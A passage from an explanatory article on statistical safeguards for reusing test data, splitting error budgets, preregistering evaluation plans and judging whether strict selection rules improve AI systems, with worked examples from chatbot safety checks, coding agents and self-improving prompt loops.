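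A team that keeps using the same prompts after a pass can see passes and failures in any order. Its tenth candidate could depend on any of 2⁹ sequences of earlier results, and Renggli and colleagues divide the error level by 2ᴴ. The table applies their formula to a test that measures accuracy to within 5 percentage points, with an error probability of 0.0001.

| Attempts and feedback | Labelled examples |
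|---|---|
| One model | 1,843 |
| 32 models, results hidden or testing stops at the first pass | 2,536 |
| 32 models, pass or fail revealed each time | 6,279 |
| 32 models, a new test set for each | 81,152 |

Reusing the test set requires surprisingly few extra examples, because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible candidates. The people who hold the test set can be separate from the developers, and the software can send results to an email inbox that the developers cannot open.

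This argument fails if the team reads the failed answers. Even if the team learns only the number of harmful answers after a veto, that number could be anything from 9 to 300, and the team might choose a different second candidate for each. Dividing the 5% among all 293 possible candidates leaves a pass mark of 3, which a candidate with a true rate of 2% would meet only 15% of the time. If the team sees which prompts failed, there are nearly 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, and no candidate could pass after correcting for that many. In MacDermott's terms, a team that rewrites the chatbot's instructions to fix the nine failures it has read is starting to train against the test by hand.

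A developer can overfit with much less information. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who learned only whether each of 50 changes to a medical-style prediction model had been approved. The starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. Whenever the test approved a change, the developer pushed further in the same direction. With 100 test cases and an uncorrected 10% error level for each test, at least one bad change was approved in 75% of the simulations. By the end, the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones, had risen by at least 0.02 according to the tests but had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. All the corrected procedures kept the chance of approving any bad change within 10%.

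### Splitting the error budget

If the team learns only that a candidate failed, it can name several finalists in advance and divide the 5% among them. If K finalists get equal shares, each check runs at α/K. The pass marks for 300 prompts are below.

| Finalists | Error level for each | Harmful answers allowed | Chance that a 2% candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 8 | 85% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 7 | 75% |
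| 5 | 1% | 6 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 5 | 44% |

About 510 prompts would bring the last figure back to 85%. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, certify the error rates of automated decisions separately for different groups of cases, and find that the number of examples needed per group grows similarly slowly as groups are added. For an 80% chance of showing that a true error rate of 5% is below a limit of 10%, they need 179 examples for one group and 450 per group for fifty. If the true rate is 9%, much closer to the limit, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407 examples. Each group needs its own examples, whereas the company's finalists can share one set of prompts.

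The company can divide its 5% limit on the chance of a false pass unequally among the candidates. A pass mark of 8 gives at most a 3.4% chance of a false pass, and a pass mark of 6 gives at most 0.7%. The team could write down a first choice with a pass mark of 8 and two reserves with a pass mark of 6 each, and the total chance of a false pass would still be at most 4.7%. The first choice would be no more likely to fail than under the strict rule, and a reserve with a true rate of 2% would pass 61% of the time.

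A team that doesn't know how many attempts it will need can divide α among them, for example by using α/2 for the first check, α/4 for the second and α/8 for the third, so that the total never exceeds α. With 300 prompts per check, the maximum number of failures allowed on the first five attempts would be 7, 6, 5, 5 and 4. A candidate with a true failure rate of 2% would have a 75% chance of passing on the first attempt and a 28% chance on the fifth.

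The same limit on the chance of passing an unsafe candidate also leaves room for a second check of one candidate. Suppose the company passes a candidate that gives at most 7 harmful answers to the first 300 prompts. Otherwise, it adds 300 more prompts and passes the candidate if it gives at most 19 harmful answers across all 600. Each check then has less than a 2.5% chance of passing an unsafe candidate. A candidate with a true rate of 3% would pass at least 65% of the time, compared with 45% under the single check. The team has to write down this extension beforehand.

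Feng and colleagues recycle part of the budget. When an update passes, the share used to test it goes to later tests. In a simulation with 15 possible updates, an equal split led to two approvals on average, recycling led to 4.5, and their best method, which also allowed for similarity between updates, led to 5.5. A veto returns nothing to the budget, so recycling helps a team making a series of updates but not one still looking for its first pass.

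### Starting with the safest candidate

Fixed-sequence testing avoids splitting the 5% significance level among candidates. The team orders the candidates before it opens the safety data, then tests them one at a time, each at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. In the flattery example, the team could test strength 6, then 7, then 8, and adopt the strongest one that passed.

The proof in *Learn then Test* (2021) depends on the first unsafe candidate in the order. The team tests later candidates only if that one passes, so if it passes any unsafe candidate, it must have passed the first. The probability of passing the first is at most α, however long the list is.

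Strengths 6 and 7 reduce flattery by 6 and 11 points and have an 85% and a 45% chance of passing. Submitting either one alone gives an expected reduction of about 5 points. If the company tests strength 6 and then strength 7, and the checks are independent, the expected reduction is

0.85 × (0.45 × 11 + 0.55 × 6) ≈ 7.0 points.

It is slightly higher if the two tend to pass together, and the limit on false passes is still 5%. This is a substantial gain over the strict rule, and it only requires running one more candidate on prompts the company already has.

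The drawback is that testing stops at the first failure. If strength 6 fails by bad luck, the team cannot try strength 7, whereas going to the runner-up after a veto means continuing after a failure. Any order is valid, but a poor one leaves good candidates untested. *Learn then Test* also allows several starting points, each tested at the error level divided by the number of starting points.

*Conformal Policy Control* also searches from safe to bold, and warns that taking the boldest candidate that looks acceptable invites the winner's curse. Its method blends the old system with the new one by capping how much more likely any answer can be than under the old system. It looks for the loosest cap that keeps the risk within the limit, so a candidate can be adopted in part. However, the system may have to generate and reject several answers for each one it gives, and the guarantee covers the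 average risk.

### Bounds on every candidate at once

The team can also calculate an upper bound for each of K candidates at error level α/K. All K bounds then hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α, so the team can look at every result and adopt any candidate that passes.

These bounds already account for choosing among the strengths, so the company would not have to split its 600 prompts, provided both halves contain the same mix of requests. With ten strengths, a strength passes if it gives at most 16 harmful answers in 600. A strength with a true rate of 2% passes 90% of the time and one with 3% passes 37%, compared with 85% and 45% under the strict rule. This works because the ten strengths were listed before anyone saw a result. If the team had used half of the prompts to write new candidates, it could not count those prompts in the bounds.

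The price rises with the length of the list. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, give a version for choosing among K policies with S guardrail measures. From each measured result, they subtract

σ√(2L/n) + 3RL/n, where L = ln(3KS / 2δ).

Here n is the number of observations, σ is the standard deviation, R reflects the range of the data and δ is the error probability. With one guardrail and δ = 0.05, increasing the number of policies from 10 to 1,000 makes the first term about a third larger. That can be enough to hide a small improvement in noisy data.

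SNPL, short for safe noisy policy learning, is designed to avoid both this drawback and the loss of data from splitting. It uses the whole dataset to choose a shortlist, but limits how much any single observation can influence which policies are on it. The shortlist therefore reveals little about the random errors in the data, so SNPL can use the same data for the bounds, with a correction for the remaining dependence. Cho and colleagues tested it on rules for deciding which customers of a large technology company should get text messages. It found acceptable policies up to four times as often as other approaches, with gains up to 2.5 times as large. These are the best cases, from a setting with many policies and weak signals. The company with ten candidates has a fairly clear measure of harm, so it would probably gain much less.

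### Test sets built for repeated use

Some methods let developers see scores repeatedly but make those scores less exact. The reusable holdout, for example, adds random noise to each score so that none reveals much about individual test cases. Feng and colleagues judge that, for many applications, such methods need either prohibitively large test sets or very large amounts of noise.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a similar protection for machine learning competitions. Their leaderboard shows a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so competitors can learn little from small random fluctuations. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), keeping the error within ε takes on the order of M/ε³ test cases for M accounts, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes eight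 times as much data, rather than the four times an ordinary test needs. The Ladder keeps the best score so far accurate, which a competition needs. A safety veto needs only a yes or no, so the company would do better with one of the methods that need less data and reveal nothing else.

### CONFIRM: a limited search after a failure

A ban on retries also prevents the team from using what it learns from a failure. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows a limited search after a failure and reserves separate data to test the result. Its system governs a language-model agent that analyses brain scans. The agent commits to an analysis plan, and ordinary code then applies five tests, including a correction for the number of hypotheses tried and a replication in other data. The system withheld 215 of 289 claims.

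A failed claim stays withheld, but the agent may propose up to five revised plans in each of three rounds. It may not change the question, the direction of the predicted effect, the datasets or the passing thresholds. Each revision counts toward the correction for multiple tests. For a single brain measure with one original test and 15 revisions, the significance level falls from 0.05 to about 0.003. Any plan that survives has passed only on data the agent searched, so Wei and colleagues test it again on holdout data.

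They varied what the agent learned after a failure. The last column gives the share of revisions tested on holdout data that the data supported.

| Feedback after a failure | Revisions evaluated | Passed on the search data | Supported on holdout data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the claim failed | 3,073 | 49 | 7% |
| The agent's own critique | 2,161 | 54 | 9% |
| Which tests failed, and what must stay fixed | 2,971 | 70 | 17% |

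Detailed feedback improved the search. In one case, the agent claimed that older people have larger ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, but ignored that different software versions had processed the scans of people of different ages. After feedback on this problem, it added the software version to the analysis, and the revised claim held up on the holdout data.

Most revisions that passed a corrected test on the search data still failed on the holdout data. The holdout test was demanding, since even claims that had passed at the first attempt met the full standard again only 25% of the time. But a team that relied on the search data alone would have accepted many revisions that the holdout data did not support. The company could do the equivalent of a holdout test by reading the nine harmful answers, treating those 300 prompts as development data from then on, and paying for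 300 new ones.

### When a ban is worth its cost

A strict ban is reasonable when the team cannot get new safety prompts and expects few of its candidates to be safe. It also helps when people badly want a candidate to pass, because one check on one candidate leaves little to argue about. The less strict alternatives require that nobody read the failed answers, that the team write down the order or the reserves beforehand, and that it count every attempt. A team under pressure to release can evade each of these conditions without fully admitting it.

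*Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* introduces OPAL, a test of whether a learned rule should replace a laboratory's fixed measurement plan, and reports a veto under these conditions. The rule chose which of 11,265 chemical compounds to photograph again, and it met six of seven requirements. The extra images counted as unnecessary for 206 (34.6%) of the 595 compounds it selected. That share was below the 35% limit, but its upper bound was 37.97%, so the laboratory kept its fixed plan. The researchers require new held-out data for any revised rule.

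A runner-up would not have helped, even though the chosen rule failed only narrowly. The researchers also ran five other rules on the same compounds for comparison, and every one that selected any compounds far exceeded the limit on another kind of error. The veto was not very surprising, because no rule had met all seven requirements in development, and the chosen one had already missed the limit that later led to the veto, with a bound of 35.11%. A staged selection rule that could return NONE would have saved the held-out data for a better candidate.

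A ban on second candidates wastes good ones when most candidates are safe, when new prompts are easy to get, or when the candidates have a natural order from mild to strong. The company's steering strengths have this order, so the company could replace its single check with a fixed sequence of checks and keep the same 5% limit on false passes.

Whichever procedure the company uses, the count of attempts carries over to new projects. If another team tests a new candidate on the same 300 prompts next year, the original error budget has to cover that check too. If anyone has used the failures to build the new candidate, no simple division of the budget is enough. Renggli and colleagues' software counts how often developers have used a test set and alerts them that they need a new one after the planned number of uses. The developers then get the old set and may read every answer in it.

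## How can others tell that the rule came first?

Suppose the company announces that its steered chatbot gave 7 harmful answers to the 300 safety prompts, and that the pass mark was 8. A customer or regulator cannot tell whether the company chose 8 before or after the check. The guarantee depends on that order, because a team that picks its pass mark afterwards can always choose one that its candidate meets. To convince outsiders, the company needs a plan that leaves no decision open and evidence that the plan existed before anyone knew the results.

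### What the plan has to settle

| Item | What the company could write |
|---|---|
| Candidates | One steering vector at ten listed strengths |
| Data split | 300 development prompts and 300 safety prompts, identified by file and version |
| Measures | The share of answers that a named grading model, with a fixed prompt, labels harmful or flattering |
| Thresholds | At most 4% harmful answers and a gain of at least 5 points in development, then at most 8 harmful answers in the check |
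| Tie-breaks | The weakest strength within 1 point of the best |
| Exclusions | No prompt comes out after the check begins |
| Crashed runs | A prompt that gets no answer runs once more with the same settings, then counts as harmful |
| Number of runs | One answer per prompt and one run of the check |
| Conclusions | Pass: "We showed, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most 5%." Veto: "We did not show this." |

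Teams easily forget about crashes, which can give them an excuse to start again after seeing some of the results. Li and Li (2026) planned for this in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, where they steered language models that had to choose between calling an outside tool, asking for more information, answering directly and declining. Their plan listed 13 conditions that would void a run. When one model's run stopped before finishing all its comparisons, they allowed one restart and repeated every comparison from scratch. They used none of the partial records and kept the failed attempt on file. According to their log, nobody had seen an outcome at that point.

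The wording of the conclusions matters because a team can describe the same numbers as a success or a disappointment. The study of early stopping, *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, fixed four verdicts before its final test, which compared a trained stopping method with the model's own exit gate:

- Fail, if the trained method lost more than one percentage point of accuracy on any of three benchmarks, however much computation it saved.
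- Pass, if it saved at least 2 points more computation than the gate and the 95% interval for the difference lay above zero.
- Fail, if the interval ruled out an advantage of 2 points.
- Inconclusive, in all other cases.

The trained method saved 5.3 points more, with an interval from 4.9 to 5.7, and lost at most 0.6 points of accuracy on any benchmark, so it passed. On two benchmarks the upper bound on its accuracy loss was above one point, but the rule used the measured loss. The researcher had already written that these two benchmarks, with 1,000 and 750 questions, were too small to show that a loss was within one point, even for a method that lost nothing. Readers therefore know that the more lenient criterion was not a reaction to the result.

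Li and Li also wrote down that if shifting the model's output scores worked as well as steering its internal state, they would not claim that steering could do something the shift could not. The shift did better on one of three models, and they claim no ranking between the methods.

### From a dated file to data that do not exist

| Commitment | What an outsider can check | What could still have happened |
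|---|---|---|
| A dated file | Very little, since its owner can change the date | The team wrote the plan afterwards |
| A published hash | The text has not changed since the team published the hash | The team had already seen the results, or hashed several plans |
| A public registry | The text and the date on which the team deposited it | The team had already run the check in private |
| Data held by another party | The team could not run the check by itself | The holder leaked the data or allowed several attempts |
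| Data that do not yet exist | Nobody had seen the results when the team registered the plan | The team registered several plans and reported one |

Having an outside evaluator hold the safety prompts does not remove the need to record the plan in advance. If nobody recorded the pass mark, the company can still choose it after hearing the result.

A dated file mainly helps a team remember what it decided, and even a genuine date may not establish what happened. *Two tests of phase-structure features for transition prediction* examined whether geometric features of a model's internal states help predict when the model will change its answer under pressure. An earlier version of the paper described one selection step as already done, and files from August contain statistics and completion flags for it. But the researcher says he first ran the code for this step on 9 September, and that code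 would have written values where the August file has blanks. The corrected version treats only the September run as established.

A cryptographic hash gives better evidence that a text has stayed the same. A function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters. Changing one comma produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second file with the same string. The company can publish the hash before the check and keep the plan private until afterward. Once the company releases the plan, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that it matches the published one.

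A company can publish a hash of its plan after seeing the results. It could run the check on Monday, write a plan to fit the results on Tuesday and publish the hash on Wednesday. It could also publish the hashes of ten plans and later reveal only the one that worked. If it keeps the hash only in its own files, it can replace both the hash and the plan.

Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, call their study preregistered and explain that they fixed and hashed the plan in their own code repository, not with a registry. They intend to release the repository on publication, so until then outsiders have to take their word for it. Such records are weak evidence for outsiders because a dishonest team can forge them all, but they can stop an honest team from talking itself into a better result.

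Mo and colleagues had many opportunities to do that. They studied software that repeatedly prompts a reasoning model for its current answer and stops the model once the answers agree. They listed 3,520 versions of this rule and set three standards. The strictest allowed accuracy to fall by at most 1 percentage point and required computation to be cut by at least 10%, while the loosest allowed a fall of 3.5 points and required a 30% cut. They promised not to relax any standard and to report an empty result if no rule passed.

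None of the 3,520 rules met any of the three standards on the development problems, and the researchers reported this as their main finding. On the training problems, 478 rules had met the strictest standard. The plan gave equal weight to each combination of model, benchmark and random seed, and with that weighting the best rule within the 1-point limit saved 0.21%. If the researchers had weighted every problem equally, it would have saved 9.13%. A team without a written plan could have made two easily defended changes, weighting every problem equally and lowering the required saving to 9%, and then reported a success.

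The standards were not impossible to meet. DEER, a method that reads the model's confidence instead of checking for agreement, met all three. (A sentence in the appendix says that the strictest standard was empty for DEER too, which contradicts the reported results.)

Software can enforce part of a commitment. In *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, a program controlled the only run on the sealed test set. Before reading any results, it compared the hashes of the plan, the chosen settings, the model file and the code with those on record. It would not start if an earlier run had left a marker file, a report or a failure record. It then created its own marker and read the results for the 8,517 test questions. Somebody later started the program again by mistake, and it blocked the second run. The attempt still overwrote the screen log of the successful run, which now survives only as text pasted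 into a working conversation. The report file is intact.

This guard protects against accidents and second thoughts, but it can't show outsiders that nobody saw the test questions some other way, because the researcher controlled the computer and the questions came from public benchmarks.

A public registry, such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework, stores the rule and its date where the company cannot alter them. In a drug trial, registration is strong evidence that the rule came first, because the researchers register before they treat any patients. It is weaker evidence for a chatbot, which can answer 300 prompts in minutes, because the registry does not show whether the company ran the test before registering.

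An outside evaluator can close this gap by writing the safety prompts and keeping them secret from the company. The Netflix Prize similarly hid its test ratings from contestants. The company would hand over the frozen chatbot and get back only "pass" or "fail". Outsiders would have to trust the evaluator to protect the prompts and count the attempts.

Withholding data from the people or software that build a candidate may not be enough if the data are public. The models in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* rewrote their software using feedback from five simple games, and the researchers tested every version on 20 other games. They also replayed the recorded moves through the benchmark's official service to check the scores. But all the games were public, so some models may have encountered them during training. The researchers say a direct test for this would need non-public games.

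### Changing the plan

A team can still amend a fixed plan as it learns, as often as it likes, until anyone sees the confirmation data, provided it dates each amendment and keeps the old version. Once someone has seen the data, new analyses count as exploratory.

*When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* labels each result as confirmatory, planned secondary, post hoc or exploratory. In one planned secondary comparison, the trained method saved only about 0.1 points more computation than a simple untrained one, with an interval from −0.4 to 0.65. The researcher discloses that they decided to emphasise this comparison after seeing the test results.

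The same study kept a failed check on the record. Before the full data collection, two ways of computing a score were supposed to agree to within 0.0001, but on one benchmark they differed by 0.000117. The researcher did not loosen the tolerance. A more precise follow-up check, with its own limit set beforehand, indicated that the difference was a rounding error, and the researcher documented the deviation and proceeded.

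A plan can also contain a mistake that the team notices too late. Li and Li required that steering break at most 5% of the decisions a model already got right, and that an upper bound on this rate also stay within 5%. They calculated the bound by resampling the observed decisions. In the only model that met all ten of their conditions, steering broke none of the 211 correct decisions, so every resample also had no broken decisions and the bound was automatically zero. The exact bound is 1.4%, which would still have passed.

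A more serious problem is that their system had tried to steer only 6 of those 211 decisions. For decisions it does steer, the exact upper bound on the breakage rate is 39.3%. They would have needed at least 59 such decisions to get that bound below 5%, the same minimum as for the company's safety prompts. Li and Li kept the verdict the plan required, but they explained the problem and stated that the model would have failed a stricter rule of this kind. That is better than quietly repairing the rule, because readers can see both the planned verdict and the reason to doubt it.

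Li and Li were just as open about how they chose what to test. On development data they had found three kinds of error that steering might correct, but they took only one to the final test, in which the model calls a tool when it should have declined. They dropped the second because the data contained no correct decisions of the relevant kind that steering could break, so the safety condition could never have failed. They dropped the third because the simpler score shift did better than steering on it. A team may use development data to make this choice, but doing so favours the error on which steering looked better. They therefore claim only that steering repaired this one error in this one model, not that it generally beats the score shift.

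The phase-structure study describes a larger departure. Under the plan he signed on 11 August, the researcher would have selected features on one block of data and evaluated them once on another. In September he applied a different rule to the five development blocks, after he had seen that the features improved predictions only by thousandths of a point on a scale from 0 to 1. The new rule left out several of the signed plan's safeguards, such as a check that the features did not make predictions worse for particular lengths of text. He looked for an amendment that authorised the switch and found none, so he now calls the result a retrospective selection. None of the 15 feature sets passed, so the switch did not produce a favourable finding. If one had passed, nobody could have known whether it would also have passed the signed rule.

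*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* reports a favourable result for its post hoc rule, which adopts whichever version had the best development score. Across 27 runs, the rule would have raised the held-out score by an average of 4.53 points out of 100 (95% interval 0.81 to 8.68), compared with the 2.80 points (−1.44 to 7.35) gained by always adopting the second revision. It would also have reduced the number of runs that got worse from 12 to 5. The rule is so obvious that the researchers probably did not search long for it, but the interval does not account for other rules they might have proposed if this one had done poorly. They say the rule still needs a prospective test.

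### Preregistering for the next model

Registration is stronger evidence that the rule came first when the results cannot exist yet. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a way to do this for research in which a language model labels data. The researcher develops the prompts, settings and analysis on current models, then registers them with a description of eligible future models. The analysis that counts uses the first eligible model released after registration.

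The description has to be precise enough for a third party to decide whether a new release qualifies. It can name model families, set limits on price or benchmark scores, and state what happens if a new family appears. It should also specify when to discard a model. In their own registration, Thomas and colleagues said they would discard any model that gave unusable answers more than half the time.

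They tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, a model labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020, before language models were widely available, as written by a person or by AI. In the other, it compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. Nothing had happened between the two days, so the model should have chosen the later day about half the time. They counted a result as "hacked" if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written or chose the later day in at least 53% of pairs.

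The 11 configurations tested varied the wording, the examples, the randomness of the answers and the number of items per prompt. Existing models were easy to push over these thresholds. Of the 13 models that gave usable answers before the registration, 12 crossed at least one threshold under at least one configuration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled no reviews as AI-written when given them one at a time, but 11% to 13% when given ten at once.

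The table covers all the models, including those released after the registration.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations of model and configuration that crossed the threshold | 12% | 24% |
| Hacks that also worked on the next model | 6 of 23 (26%) | 12 of 44 (27%) |
| Hacks that the protocol would have stopped | 73.9% | 72.7% |

On the food diaries, a configuration that had worked on one model was barely more likely than any other to work on the next. Many of these hacks were probably luck. A model guessing at random on 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time. A conventional significance test would have required 59%, which only two combinations reached. On the peer reviews, a successful configuration was about twice as likely as an average one to cross the threshold on the next model, so some configurations probably did bias the models. The protocol clearly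 stops lucky results from counting, but the evidence that it stops prompts that reliably bias models is weaker.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on AsPredicted on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven hacks had worked on GPT-5.4, the last model before the registration, and only one of them worked on Grok 4.20. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the share that no longer worked runs from 42% to almost 100%. GPT-5.4 was so new that the registration had not listed it among the earlier models. Starting from GPT-5.3 instead would have given five hacks, none of which worked on Grok 4.20, so adding GPT-5.4 late did not create the result.

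A dishonest researcher could register the configuration with the strongest effect on the latest model, or the one that had worked most often so far, but at least 60% of these attempts failed on the next model. When Thomas and colleagues looked at one provider at a time, at least half failed, though some of these groups were very small. The protocol did not seem to hide real effects either. When they resampled the diaries to create a true difference, a test on the next model confirmed it about as often as a repeat test on the same model.

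Waiting for a newer model without registering gives much less protection. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one configuration, so a researcher who waited and then searched would often have found a configuration that worked. A researcher could also register many configurations and report only the one that worked. AsPredicted makes this harder by blocking near-duplicate submissions, and the Open Science Framework does so by making registrations public after an embargo, but it is still possible.

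Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of only 10.3 days for the next eligible model. Both tasks had 100 yes-or-no items, so it is unclear how well the method works for free-form answers or numerical scores.

The company cannot apply this protocol to the chatbot, because its steering vector was made for one model and would probably not work on the next. The company could instead apply the protocol to the grading model, by promising to grade the safety answers with the first eligible model released after the registration. It could not have tuned anything to that grader, but it also would not know how well the grader worked. The plan should therefore require the grader to pass a test on answers with known labels before it grades any answers from the check.

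The company could also register its plan and freeze the chatbot before anyone writes the 300 safety prompts. Then nobody could have known the result when the company set its pass mark. The plan would have to specify which kinds of request to cover, and someone outside the company should write the prompts, since a writer who wanted the chatbot to pass could make them easy.

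## Do pipelines that follow such rules make better decisions?

A rule fixed in advance can make a team's reports more accurate, lead the team to better systems, or both. For example, a team that rejects every candidate never announces a false gain, but it never improves anything. If a team always adopts the top scorer, it will exaggerate its progress, though the top scorer may still be the best choice. Experiments from 2026 clearly show that fresh data make reports more accurate, but their results conflict on whether stricter rules also produce better systems.

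### Three changes to a coding agent

In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, Nguyen (2026) followed a full selection rule three times without confirming an improvement. The work was for a competition in which a small language model, Gemma 4 E4B, fixes reported bugs in public software projects. An agent solves a task if its fix passes hidden tests. Teams may enter only once a day, and an unchanged entry's score can easily move by one or two tasks out of 58, so Nguyen had to compare versions locally. AI agents wrote the variants, ran the experiments and froze the plans.

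Each programme began with several variants of the same agent. A screen ran the variants and the unchanged agent twice on each of 48 tasks, and the variant that solved the most became the candidate. Nguyen then registered the candidate, the tasks, the pass rule and the analysis script, and ran the candidate and the unchanged agent four times on each of a set of tasks outside the screen. To pass, the candidate had to:

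- solve at least 3.45 percentage points more, which equals two of the competition's 58 tasks;
- reach a one-sided p-value of at most 0.025, in a test that treats each software project as a unit because tasks from one project tend to succeed or fail together;
- improve on at least three projects, and stay ahead whichever single project Nguyen left out;
- take at most 1.2 times as long, without causing more infrastructure errors.

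The first confirmation also limited how much the candidate could lose on any one project.

| What changed | Variants screened | Lead in the screen (points) | New tasks | Solved runs, unchanged agent | Solved runs, candidate | Gain (points) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 5 | +6.2 | 72 | 63 of 288 | 62 of 288 | −0.35 | 0.60 |
| File editing | 2 | +1.0 | 128 | 103 of 512 | 101 of 512 | −0.39 | 0.60 |
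| Added sub-agent | 2 | +5.2 | 128 | 97 of 512 | 118 of 512 | +4.10 | 0.04 |

None of the three passed. The leads averaged 4.1 points in the screens and 1.1 points on the new tasks.

Luck could have produced all three leads. Nguyen estimates that if all variants are equal to the unchanged agent, the best of five will lead it by 2.4 points on average, and the best of two by 1.2. Leads as large as the observed ones would then occur 9%, 59% and 10% of the time. All five variants beat the unchanged agent in the prompt screen, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they were all compared with the same score, which happened to be the unchanged agent's lowest total of the three screens.

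The screens were also less informative than their 48 tasks suggest. The unchanged agent never solved 34 of the tasks in six attempts, so most of the differences came from the other 14. Nguyen estimates that ranking the variants properly would take about 830 runs per variant instead of 96, and 830 is more than a confirmation takes. A small screen can still weed out broken versions.

### The candidate that nearly passed

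The version with the added sub-agent met every condition except the p-value. Its lead of 21 solved runs is 2.9 times the standard deviation from rerunning the same agents on the same tasks, so it is very probably better on those 128 tasks. The p-value of 0.04 concerns whether the gain would carry over to other software projects, which is harder to establish. It gained on nine projects and lost on six, and most of the net gain came from three projects that together had only 27 of the tasks.

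Before the run, Nguyen estimated that a confirmation of this size would detect a real gain of 3.45 points only about half the time. More data would not fully solve this, because a candidate whose true gain is exactly 3.45 points will measure below that minimum about half the time, however many tasks it runs on. The veto is therefore weak evidence that the change was useless.

There are also reasons to doubt the gain. The p-value does not account for the two earlier attempts, and dividing the 0.025 threshold by three would have lowered it to 0.0083. The 128 tasks were no longer fully untouched, because they had already been used in the file-editing confirmation and the AI agents knew that result when they built the new candidate. They had also scanned commands from the earlier runs to fix a fault in the candidate, though without using information about which tasks had been solved. The registration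 disclosed all of this. The unchanged agent also did slightly worse the second time. Against its earlier total of 103, the candidate would have led by 15 runs.

Nguyen says that another test needs tasks no experiment has used. Only 100 of the 579 validated tasks were still unused, and 68 of those come from a single project.

The rule clearly made the report more accurate, because a report based on the screens would have listed three improvements. It is much less clear whether the rule led to a better agent. Adopting all three leaders in turn might have added two changes with no detectable effect and one that helped. The competition's scores aren't enough to tell, because the sub-agent version scored 0.05 and the unchanged agent 0.06, with one run each.

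### How often the pass rule would be wrong

Before using the pass rule, Nguyen simulated it on two panels, one with 72 tasks from 18 projects and the other with 200 tasks from 20 projects.

| Simulated candidate | Passes, 72 tasks | Passes, 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on any project | 0.2–1.9% | 0–0.5% |
| No average effect, but breaks a fifth of the projects | 7.5% | 8.4% |
| No effect, and the team drops the worst tasks after seeing the results | 31.75% | 40.75% |
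| A gain of 5.2 points spread evenly | about 60% | about 90% |
| A gain limited to four projects | 15.9% | 24.9% |

Dropping tasks did far more damage than anything else in the simulations, and using the larger panel did not prevent it. The chatbot company dropped tasks when it removed three ambiguous prompts after a narrow failure. When tasks are dropped, a useless candidate passes about a third of the time, even though the rule still has five conditions and a low significance level.

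The rule also makes errors when a change affects projects unevenly. If a candidate helps some projects and breaks others, with no average benefit, the rule wrongly passes it about 8% of the time. The rule usually misses a real gain that is confined to a few projects.

### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

Nguyen made three decisions over several days. Software can make hundreds by proposing a change, testing it and deciding whether to keep it before proposing the next. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang studied language models that rewrite their own instructions this way.

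In each round, the loop gives the model its current instruction and four questions it got wrong, and the model writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores them on a selection set and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current one, a rule called greedy acceptance. It uses the same selection set in every round, so after 20 rounds it has compared up to 80 rewrites on the same questions. Hu and Tang measured real accuracy on 600 questions that the loop never used.

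A dated plan set out five hypotheses before the first of 336 runs. The main runs used two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The tasks were TREC (sorting questions into 50 types), Banking77 (sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The table shows results for greedy loops, averaged over eight runs. "Excess" is the loop's final score on its own selection set minus its real accuracy. "Real gain" is the improvement over the starting instruction. Both are in percentage points.

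| Task and model | Excess, 16 questions | Excess, 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

With 16 questions, the loops overstated their accuracy by 13 to 20 points, and with 256 by 1 to 5. The reduction was statistically significant in every case except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. On Banking77, the reported improvement with 16 questions was 12.5 points, while real accuracy fell slightly.

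The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, but it required sixteen times as much testing. It brought no detectable improvement on GSM8K. A team that wants a better system may therefore use a much larger test set and get only a more accurate score.

The same problem occurs with newer models and published tools. Hu and Tang gave GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically, a strong starting point and 16 validation questions. With the newer Qwen3.5-4B model, GEPA reported gains of 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

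Hu and Tang measured the gain more accurately by scoring only two instructions, the original and the one in place after 19 rounds, on 64 questions that had played no part in selection. In loops with 16 selection questions, this removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, using about a tenth of the loop's testing budget. The loop could use any selection rule, because the 64 questions affected no decision. But an error of 5.7 points is about as large as the average real gain, and detecting gains of a few points would take several hundred questions.

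### Stricter acceptance did not help

The plan compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules:

- A significance test accepts the best rewrite only if it beats the current instruction at the 5% level. It counts the questions that only one of the two answers correctly.
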